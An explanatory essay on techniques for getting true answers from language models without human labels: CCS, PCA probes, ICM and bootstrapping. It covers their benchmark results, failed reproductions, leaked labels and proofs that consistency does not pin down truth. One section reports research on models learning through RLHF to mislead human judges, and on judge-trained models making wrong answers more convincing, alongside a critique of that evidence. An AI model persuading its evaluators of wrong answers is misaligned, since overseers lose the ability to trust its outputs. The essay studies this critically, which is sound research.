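# Why no current technique reliably gets true answers from language models under realistic data conditions

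## The problem and the techniques

A large language model is a program that continues text. It learns a great deal about the world from the human writing it is trained on, but learning to continue text does not ensure that it gives true answers. It may well answer a question with a popular misconception, because misconceptions are common in text. Developers usually correct for this by training the model further on human labels. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or they mark its answers as right or wrong. This method depends on people being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, which they often cannot do for a long proof, a large body of unfamiliar code or an open research question. Several techniques now try to get true answers from a model without relying on human judgement of the task itself.

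### Why human labels fail

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people reproduces their errors, while a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters miss. The researchers expected both to persist in larger models, because the problems come from what the training rewards, and the model may be able to answer correctly.

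*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) measured a case in which the labels were poor. The task was to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was the man's. Five human annotators were 60% accurate on the test examples, where guessing gives 50%, and only 53.8% accurate on the examples meant to teach the model. A pretrained model reached about 80% with correct labels. It scored lower with the human labels, so they failed to bring out an ability the model had.

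Evidence for the second failure is more contested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the language model to score well on it. People had three minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about a long passage. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, while the share of answers that were correct barely changed.

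Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model never saw the passage, and that the language model saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. Under those conditions, a model cannot learn to answer correctly and has little to learn except how to persuade. In the one setting they reran, with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. How strongly that incentive acts in ordinary training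 remains unknown. Still, their fix was largely to give the reward model the information it needed to recognise a correct answer, and nobody can do that for tasks humans cannot check.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that raters can also mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. It calls the general difficulty scalable oversight, the usual term. Using another model as the judge does not obviously solve the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that a model trained against a judge with no reference answer can make its wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate.

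### The test situation

The alternative is to look for a signal of truth in the model itself. Researchers describe this as steering the model towards truthful outputs. "Steering" in this sense means getting a model's verdicts to track the truth, whether by choosing a prompt, reading the model's internal state or training it further. (Elsewhere the word often refers to altering that internal state while the model runs, which is a narrower idea.)

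Each technique gives a claim a number called a truth score, and a higher score means the claim is more likely true. The claim might be a worked solution to a problem, a politician's statement or the assertion that a sequence of computer commands is suspicious. The techniques only judge claims, so someone or something else has to supply them. The techniques can still help produce answers, because one that judges claims well can provide the reward for training a model that writes answers.

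Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built the broadest test of such techniques discussed here. Their set-up imitates the position of a developer who faces a task that people cannot judge. The developer has three things:

- a hard set, which contains examples of the task of interest without labels;
- an easy set, which contains examples of a much simpler task with correct labels;
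- a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to continue text and has had no later training on human instructions or ratings.

The third item is needed because later training of that kind would bring back the human supervision that the test is meant to exclude. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and they gave their verdicts immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Unsupervised elicitation techniques use only the hard set, while easy-to-hard generalization techniques train on the easy set in the hope that the result carries over to the hard set.

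During training, a technique may not use the correct labels of the hard set, or any information about what share of the examples is true, which other features stand out in them, or whether every example has a definite answer. The researchers use the correct labels afterwards to test the technique on held-out examples. The "hard" tasks must therefore be ones that people can check, so the difficulty is simulated. A developer with a task that people could not check would have no such labels, and a failed technique would still produce scores that looked much like those of one that worked.

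Much of the testing uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The claims come from the 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, who had language models write several solutions to each problem and judged whether each solution was correct by both its final answer and its steps. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the steps with the official solution, so the "correct" labels depend partly on a model's judgement. Canavan and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem.

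### Three ways to score one claim

One of these solutions concerns Arnel, who has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He gave five friends eight pencils each, which makes 40, and kept ten, for a total of 50. The solution's claim that each box held five is correct.

**A zero-shot prompt** contains the problem, the solution and the unfinished sentence "I think this claim is". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the technique reads off two of them:

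$$\text{truth score} = \log p(\text{True}) - \log p(\text{False})$$

For example, if the model gave "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" a probability of 0.20, the score would be log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The score ignores the remaining half of the probability, which would be spread over other words. A positive score means only that the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False" as the next word. These probabilities reflect what people tend to write as well as whether the sum is right, and they can depend on trivial details of the prompt. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, noticed that the prompts in an earlier experiment ended in a stray space. Llama normally treats a space as the beginning of the next word, so a space at the end of the prompt makes the model expect a number next. Removing the space improved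 the results somewhat.

**A few-shot prompt** puts several other problems and solutions before Arnel's, each already followed by "True" or "False". The formula for the score stays the same, but the probabilities that go into it change. The examples show the model both what sort of word belongs in the gap and which solutions count as true. To separate these effects, researchers use random few-shot prompting, in which a coin toss decides each label, and golden few-shot prompting, in which every label is correct.

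On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy to about 61%, roughly ten points above the zero-shot prompt, which was close to guessing. Correct labels raised it to about 68%, so more than half of the improvement was possible without any correct information in the labels. A technique that beats a zero-shot prompt by ten points on this task may therefore have taught the model only the format of the answer. A developer without correct labels can use labels from the model itself, as bootstrapped few-shot prompting and internal coherence maximization (ICM) do in different ways.

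**A probe** uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes internally at each word, rather than what the model would write next. The researchers complete the sentence about Arnel's solution twice, once with "True" and once with "False". The two resulting texts, called a contrast pair, differ in their last word and in whether they are correct. The technique takes the activations at the last word of each text from one layer of the model, written $\phi^+$ for the "True" version and $\phi^-$ for the "False" version.

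Most of the difference between the two probably concerns the last word itself. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract from each $\phi^+$ the average of all the "True" versions in the training set, $\mu^+$, and from each $\phi^-$ the average of all the "False" versions, $\mu^-$. The probe is a direction $\theta$ in the space of activations, and in the test by Canavan and colleagues the score measures how far apart the two halves of the pair lie along it:

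$$\text{truth score} = \theta \cdot \big[(\phi^+ - \mu^+) - (\phi^- - \mu^-)\big]$$

For example, suppose that activations consisted of just two numbers, the first depending on the last word and the second on whether the text is correct. Arnel's solution might give (3, 1) with "True" and (−3, −1) with "False". A wrong solution, which omits the ten pencils he kept and gets four per box, would give (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average is (3, 0) for "True" and (−3, 0) for "False". Subtracting these averages leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for Arnel's solution and the reverse for the wrong one. A probe that points along the second number then scores the right solution 2 and the wrong one −2.

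Real activations have thousands of numbers, and nothing marks which ones relate to truth, so all the difficulty lies in choosing $\theta$. The probing techniques differ mainly in how they choose it. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that confidently gives opposite classifications to the two halves of each pair, and a PCA probe takes the direction along which the pairs differ most. These methods don't need labels to find a direction, but they don't determine which end of it means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the better result, which requires correct labels, and the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K. Both choices favour the probes, so if the probes still fail, that is stronger evidence against them.

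An ensemble combines the scores of many probes, in the hope that truth is among the features they have found. A hybrid draws candidate features from the hard data and uses the labels of the easy data to rule out the wrong ones.

### How to read the results

Some experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Others report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one. For example, if two true claims score 2.1 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.3, there are four ways to pair a true claim with a false one. The true claim scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.9, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

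AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rose by 3, all four claims would score above zero, and a rule that calls positive scores true would drop from 75% accuracy to 50%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.75. This makes it a fair measure for techniques that have no natural dividing line between true and false. However, it doesn't detect overconfidence, and the researchers need a second measure for questions without a definite answer.

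A score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing the range of achievable scores. Baselines mark the bottom of that range by showing what score is possible without the technique's contribution. Ceilings mark the top and come from a comparable technique that has the correct labels.

| | Prompts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | zero-shot; random few-shot | random direction |
| No labels | bootstrapped few-shot | CCS; PCA |
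| Labels from the easy set only | – | easy-to-hard probe |
| Ceilings | golden few-shot | supervised probe |

Ceilings also help show why a technique failed. If a probe trained without labels does badly but a supervised probe on the same activations does well, the information was present and the technique failed to find it. If both do badly, the model may not represent the answer in a form that this type of probe can detect, in which case a better way of choosing the direction would not help.

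Most earlier results came from benchmarks that happen to be kind to these techniques, as Shrivastava and colleagues said of their own. Canavan and colleagues took away three of the kindnesses:

- In some of their datasets, a feature other than truth, such as the political leaning of a statement, is more prominent in the model than truth is.
- In others, the training examples are mostly or entirely of one kind, as when nearly every sequence of commands in a security log is harmless.
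- In the last, some of the claims are political value judgements, which have no correct answer and ought to receive middling scores.

Some techniques worked on particular datasets, in a few cases surprisingly well, but none worked reliably under any of the three conditions. The ensembles and hybrids that the researchers tried as remedies recovered only part of the lost performance.

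## Label-free methods on standard benchmarks

Before those tests, techniques that need no labels had performed well. In 2022, contrast-consistent search (CCS) beat ordinary prompting on a collection of ten datasets. In 2025, researchers mostly at Anthropic reported that training a model on labels from internal coherence maximization (ICM) worked about as well as training it on correct labels. Later researchers recovered most of ICM's gains with much simpler methods and had trouble getting ICM itself to run as described.

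### How contrast-consistent search works

Exactly one of a clear-cut claim and its negation is true. If a model's activations record whether a text is correct, then a probe that reads this record should label one half of a contrast pair true and the other false. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to behave this way, so they searched for a direction in the activations that does this.

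The search begins with the normalisation described earlier. Without this step, a probe could rely on the last word alone, accepting every text that ends in "Yes" and rejecting every text that ends in "No". Its outputs would be perfectly consistent but useless for telling which answers are true.

The probe then turns each normalised activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text $x$ is true:

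$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

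The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Some example values show why CCS needs both:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

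A probe that output 0.5 for everything would have no consistency loss, and one that output values near 0 for everything would have almost no confidence loss. Only a probe that gives one half of each pair a high probability and the other half a low one has a low total loss. Burns and colleagues trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, which required no labels.

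To judge a new question, the probe averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes":

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\big]$$

If the probe gave the "Yes" text 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3, the average would be 0.75, and the verdict would be "Yes".

However, the losses are the same if every verdict is reversed, as the top two rows of the table show. Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to choose whichever version was more accurate, so the reported accuracy on a test set cannot fall below 50%. They also described a way to identify the "false" side without labels. If a probe puts two claims on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the statement that both are true must be false. The side that combined statement falls on is therefore the "false" side. This method requires a model that can evaluate combined statements, and Burns and colleagues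 did not use it for their reported results.

### What it achieved

The ten datasets covered review sentiment, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense, all recast as questions with two possible answers. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues balanced the labels, sampled up to 1,000 examples and used about nine prompt wordings. They ran six models but left one, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

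CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for its main competitor, calibrated zero-shot prompting. Calibrated prompting asks the model directly, then sets the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. This adjustment added more than four points to plain zero-shot prompting, and it relies on balanced labels. A probe trained with correct labels, which served as the ceiling, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the trained probe.

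The gain behind that average also varied a lot between models. T5 scored 58.8% with calibrated prompting and 71.5% with CCS. Across the other four models the mean gain was a little under two points, and RoBERTa scored two points lower with CCS. CCS was less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

To test whether CCS can recover answers that the model's own output gets wrong, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of calibrated prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The effect was much the same when the opening answers were correct, so the odd prefix may simply have disrupted the output, and the result isn't clear evidence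 that CCS reads what the model "knows" when its output is wrong. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence for CCS. The researchers set up DeBERTa so that its outputs should carry little information about whether an Amazon review was positive. Prompting reached 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7% using activations from the same setup. CCS therefore seems able to find information that is hard to get from the output, at least for something as conspicuous as a review's sentiment.

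### The PCA probe

Burns and colleagues got almost the same accuracy, 70.1%, from a simpler method based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. The method subtracts the normalised "No" activation from the normalised "Yes" activation in each contrast pair, then applies PCA to the differences. The two texts in a pair are nearly identical except that one is correct and the other isn't, so the difference should mostly concern truth, pointing one way when "Yes" is right and the opposite way when "No" is right.

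In the earlier example with two-number activations, the difference is (0, 2) for Arnel's correct solution and (0, −2) for the wrong one. These differences vary only in the second number, so PCA picks that direction. The probe then sorts new claims by which side of zero they fall on along it.

The researchers took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning prominent enough for a crude method to find. It evidently was on these datasets, but PCA picks out whichever property of the claims the differences vary with most, and that may not be truth. The CCS loss looks more specific to truth, but later proofs showed that other features can satisfy it just as well.

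### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM works with the model's predictions rather than its activations. It labels a whole dataset at once, and the labels serve as examples in a few-shot prompt or as training data for fine-tuning the model. Wen and colleagues score a proposed set of labels $D$ on two properties.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The method hides one label $y_i$, puts the remaining labelled examples into the prompt, and reads off the log probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example $x_i$ and adds up the results:

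$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

If the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise, such as "True" for correct solutions and "False" for wrong ones, the score is high. But it would also be high if every label were "True", since nothing is easier to predict. To rule this out, the method counts logical inconsistencies, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, which are pairs of labels that contradict each other. Two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be true, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The combined score is:

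$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and Wen and colleagues usually started with 50.

They illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency requires exactly one true claim in each opposing pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them mix standards, for example by favouring both honesty and cheating, and are hard to predict. The other two are coherent, with one favouring honesty and correct code and the other favouring lying and cheating. The sensible labelling scores higher because the model assigns a higher probability to "harmless" describing honesty than lying. Logic contributes very little to this result, which comes almost entirely from what the model learned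 about the word.

With a thousand examples there are $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, so nobody can check them all. ICM looks for a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example. Unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones are 100 times as likely to come up, and the search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
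3. Put the other labelled examples in the prompt and take the label to which the model gives the higher probability.
4. Resolve any contradictions this creates, by trying the permitted combinations of labels and keeping the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U(D)$. If it changes the score by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search would keep a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. This lets it escape from a bad start and become more stable later. The number of initial labels also matters. With none, the model has no context for the task, and if every example starts with a random label, the search often gets stuck.

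### The results for ICM

Wen and colleagues tested the labels on four tasks, including the GSM8K and author-gender tasks described earlier. In TruthfulQA, the model judges whether an answer is right, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges which of two responses to a user is more helpful and harmless. They used the smaller Llama model for GSM8K and the larger one for the other three tasks. GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca each had between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples.

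The table gives accuracy in per cent on the test examples. "Reference labels" are the correct labels, except on Alpaca, where each label comes from one human rater and accuracy means agreement with the majority of four raters. The researchers also trained Llama on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, and ran CCS. For CCS, they reported results from the best layer and the better of the two directions.

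| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

On three of the four tasks, ICM came within about a point of correct labels, and on Alpaca it beat human labels. The author-gender result is notable because people had scored only 60% on that task. The researchers write that they first thought the results were too good to be true, so they repeated the experiments, ran the search on a copy of the data without the labels, and had a colleague replicate the findings on another model with separate code.

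They also checked whether the models were just insensitive to mistakes in the labels. Labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random worked substantially worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same on a very different task. They used ICM to label survey answers as typical or untypical of a country or a political group, and asked the model to predict the group's other opinions. With the larger Llama model, accuracy for countries was 71.7% with ICM labels and 71.2% with labels from the real surveys. For American political groups, it was 81.9% and 81.0%. Labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse on both.

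So a model learns more from coherent labels than from scattered ones of the same accuracy. The survey experiment also shows that ICM isn't specific to truth. It recovered the views of Democrats as readily as those of Republicans, because the prompt named the group and the model had learned what such people tend to think. A model would presumably learn the wrong property just as well from labels that coherently followed it. The method also needs a capable model that has learned about the subject. Mahbub and colleagues found that a small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM labels than with zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets. Even with the larger Llama model, ICM labels gave no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy fell for Brazil.

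### An assistant trained without human labels

The most ambitious test was a chat assistant. *Unsupervised Elicitation* first described a version that used the small Haiku models, and noted that ICM could not handle long inputs because all the labelled examples had to fit into one prompt. For the later version, with Claude 4 Sonnet, Wen, Ankner and colleagues instead divided the data into parts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on all the parts but one, and used that copy to relabel the part left out.

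They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses in this way, according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained a reward model on these labels. They then used that reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant was trained the same way, except that its reward model learned from high-quality human labels. The two assistants had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

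It is impressive that this works at all, but I would read "matches human supervision" with some care because of how the comparison worked.

The scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people or from checking the answers. The unsupervised assistant fell behind in maths and coding, where right and wrong are clearest. The reward models show a similar gap. With 5,000 human labels, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model was better on average than its unsupervised counterpart, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66% while most of the others scored close to chance.

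### How much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of ICM produced the gains. They measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and correct labels each simpler method closed. On GSM8K, random labels closed more than half of the gap.

Random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label scored within a point of correct labels. Most of the apparent success at elicitation on that dataset comes from the model inferring what the question is.

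The most useful addition was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which feeds the model's own predictions back to it:

1. Ask the model about a random subset of the training examples with a zero-shot prompt.
2. Choose eight of the predictions, half "True" and half "False", and use them as the labelled examples in prompts that label a new subset.
3. Choose 128 of the new predictions in the same way, and use them in the prompts for the test examples.

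The idea is that slightly better predictions make a slightly better prompt, which improves the predictions again. On GSM8K, accuracy took two rounds to improve much. The loop could also amplify a mistake if the early predictions favoured some property other than truth.

The other useful component was logical consistency. Between rounds, the researchers marked the highest-scoring solution to each maths problem true if its score was positive, along with any other solution that reached the same answer. They marked the rest false. Bootstrapping with this correction closed 83 to 100% of the gap, and fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91 to 99%. Results close to ICM's therefore don't require its search for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly.

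The author-gender result also shrank. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy from zero-shot prompting and about 78% with correct labels. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting. Shrivastava and colleagues were not sure why their zero-shot figure was higher, though differences in the prompt may be part of the reason. On their figures, zero-shot prompting already beats the human annotators by a wide margin and leaves only about three points for any technique to recover.

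### Larger datasets, failed reproductions and leaked labels

The near-match with correct labels also depended on the amount of data. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 training examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around ten points. The unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. This is probably because a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, while training on its own labels can only bring out what it has already learned. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on this much data, so it might have done better.

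ICM would have been difficult to run. It reprocesses every labelled example whenever it evaluates a new one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The results were also hard to reproduce. With the official code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping the search at its peak would require correct labels, which the method's intended users don't have. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Mahbub and colleagues did get good results from ICM, using several random starts and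 keeping the labels with the highest score, but they used other datasets and their team included one of the original researchers. ICM can evidently work, but it is unclear how reliably.

The TruthfulQA experiment had a more basic problem. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as a ban on two different answers both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiment instead required answers to the same question to share a label if their correct labels were the same, and to have opposite labels if not. This leaks information about the correct labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all answers with the same correct label. The rule therefore makes them all true or all false, so if the model can tell that one of them is wrong, it will also label the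 others correctly.

Removing the labels from the data file would not remove this leak if the file still recorded which answers belonged together. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that TruthfulQA accuracy was only moderately worse without the consistency rule. But the 90.9% is not a clean measurement, and neither are the TruthfulQA figures for the simpler methods, which used the same rule for comparison.

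### What the benchmarks have in common

These datasets have all three of the kindnesses that Canavan and colleagues later took away, and the techniques make use of each of them.

The training labels are roughly balanced. Burns and colleagues balanced theirs deliberately, and bootstrapping fills its prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False" predictions. If only one command sequence in a hundred were malicious, half the sequences in the prompt would still be marked as suspicious, and most of those marks would be wrong unless the first round of predictions was very accurate.

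Every example in these benchmarks has a definite answer, or is at least labelled as if it does. The CCS confidence loss pushes towards a confident answer on each pair, and ICM has to label every example "True" or "False", which does no harm when a right answer exists.

Finally, in these benchmarks, no other feature is more prominent than the one the researchers want. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, which the model had no reason to associate with good poetry, ICM did no better than guessing. TruthfulQA comes closest to being an exception, since popular misconceptions compete with the right answers, but it is also the dataset with the leak.

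A technique that finds the truth would do well on such benchmarks, but so would one that finds whatever property is most prominent and fits the prompt, because here that property coincides with truth. Developers therefore can't use high accuracy to determine which kind of technique they have, and the difference matters only on tasks where that property and truth diverge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, which is that methods like ICM and bootstrapping should succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the source of the correct answers. That assumption is reasonable for school mathematics and common misconceptions, but it still needs to be shown for questions that people cannot answer and about which they may have written a great deal that is wrong.

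## What can be proved about consistency as a guide to truth

Burns and colleagues had hoped that logic could compensate for human error. They expected few features other than truth to take opposite values on a claim and its negation. If they were right, a search for a feature that does so could find only a few, whatever people have written about the subject.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not narrow the search in this way. A later theory by Qiu and colleagues gives a condition under which coherent answers are also accurate. However, the condition depends on what the model learned from its training text, and it fails if that text contains a widespread, coherent error.

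### Any yes/no property can satisfy the CCS loss

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question $q_i$. It could be the correct answer, with 1 for "Yes", but it could also be whether the question mentions an animal. Theorem 1 of Farquhar and colleagues concerns the probe that copies this rule:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its averaged verdict $\tilde p(q_i)$ is exactly $h(q_i)$. Substituting the probe's two values into the loss gives a consistency loss of $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$ and a confidence loss of $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0.

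Here is the animal rule applied to four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven an even number? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do whales lay eggs? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

A probe can have zero loss and still give the right verdict on only two of four questions, in which case reversing all its verdicts would also get two right. In fact, each of the 16 possible sets of verdicts on four questions can be produced by a probe with zero loss.

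This happens because the two texts in a contrast pair give the only two possible answers to one question, so any rule that accepts one answer and rejects the other is consistent under negation. The loss is low whenever the probe does this on every question, whether or not the answers it accepts are true.

### Imperfect probes

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so one might hope that truth still has the lowest loss among the probes that training can actually produce. Theorem 2 shows that the loss gives no reason to expect this. Take any probe $p$, let $f_p(q_i)$ be its verdict on a question, and let $g$ be any other rule for answering the questions. Then define a new probe:

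$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \big[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\big], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$$

The term in square brackets is 0 if $p$ and $g$ agree on the question, and the outputs don't change. If they disagree, the term is 1, and each output becomes one minus its old value. The new probe has the same loss as the old one but gives the same answers as $g$.

For example, suppose that a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, and $g$ calls for the opposite verdict:

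| | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Verdict | Consistency loss | Original confidence loss | Corrected confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| New probe | 0.1 | 0.8 | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As the table shows, the theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term looks only for outputs near 0, which pulls the probe's outputs downwards for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a version that treats 0 and 1 alike:

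$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-),\, 1-p(x^+),\, 1-p(x^-)\}^2$$

The original loss would have been lower for the new probe here, but that difference is unrelated to which answer is true, and it disappears when the two outputs add up to 1. Theorem 1 holds for both versions of the loss.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them.

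The animal rule illustrates the difference. A model's activations may well contain a number that is high when a question mentions an animal. But that number would be the same for both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that relied on it would give both the same output, and its loss could not fall below 0.2. To score well, the probe needs a number that is high when the text mentions an animal and ends in "Yes", or doesn't mention one and ends in "No". There is no obvious reason for a model to compute that. There is more reason for it to compute whether the last word matches the correct answer, or whether it matches an opinion expressed by someone in the text.

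A linear probe can also fit almost any set of verdicts if it has more weights than there are training texts, but that would be memorisation and would not carry over to new questions.

When training could find several low-loss probes, which one it finds depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training set-up to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Farquhar and colleagues note that the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model can all affect this bias, and that there is no robust argument that any of them favours truth. In practice, the bias tends to favour whatever is most salient in the activations.

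The theorems remove the theoretical reason to expect CCS to work on a new task, though they don't prove that it fails. That leaves its benchmark results as the main evidence. Those results don't depend much on the consistency loss, since the PCA probe doesn't use consistency and does nearly as well. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS sometimes did learn to detect a random word or a stated opinion instead of truth.

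### The identification problem

A consistency test could include more rules of logic. For example, if "A and B" is true, then A and B must each be true. The animal rule violates this requirement because it answers "Yes" to "Are cats mammals, and is Paris in France?", which mentions cats, but "No" to "Is Paris in France?" Enough requirements of this kind would probably eliminate most arbitrary properties.

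Logical consistency conditions would not rule out the beliefs of a person who is consistent but wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent what other people believe, because this helps predict what those people write. Such beliefs can obey all the same logical rules as the truth. The method therefore has an identification problem, because several features meet every condition it imposes and the conditions cannot determine which one is truth.

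Farquhar and colleagues discuss Burns's reply that there will be only a few such features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. They might do this by looking at questions that people know they cannot answer. A feature that tracks human opinion should favor neither answer on these, while the model's own knowledge might favor one. But this wouldn't help where people are confident and wrong, because then both features would favor an answer. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list would be short, because to predict text on the internet, it helps a model to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

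ICM has the same problem, because mutual predictability rewards any pattern that the model can recognise.

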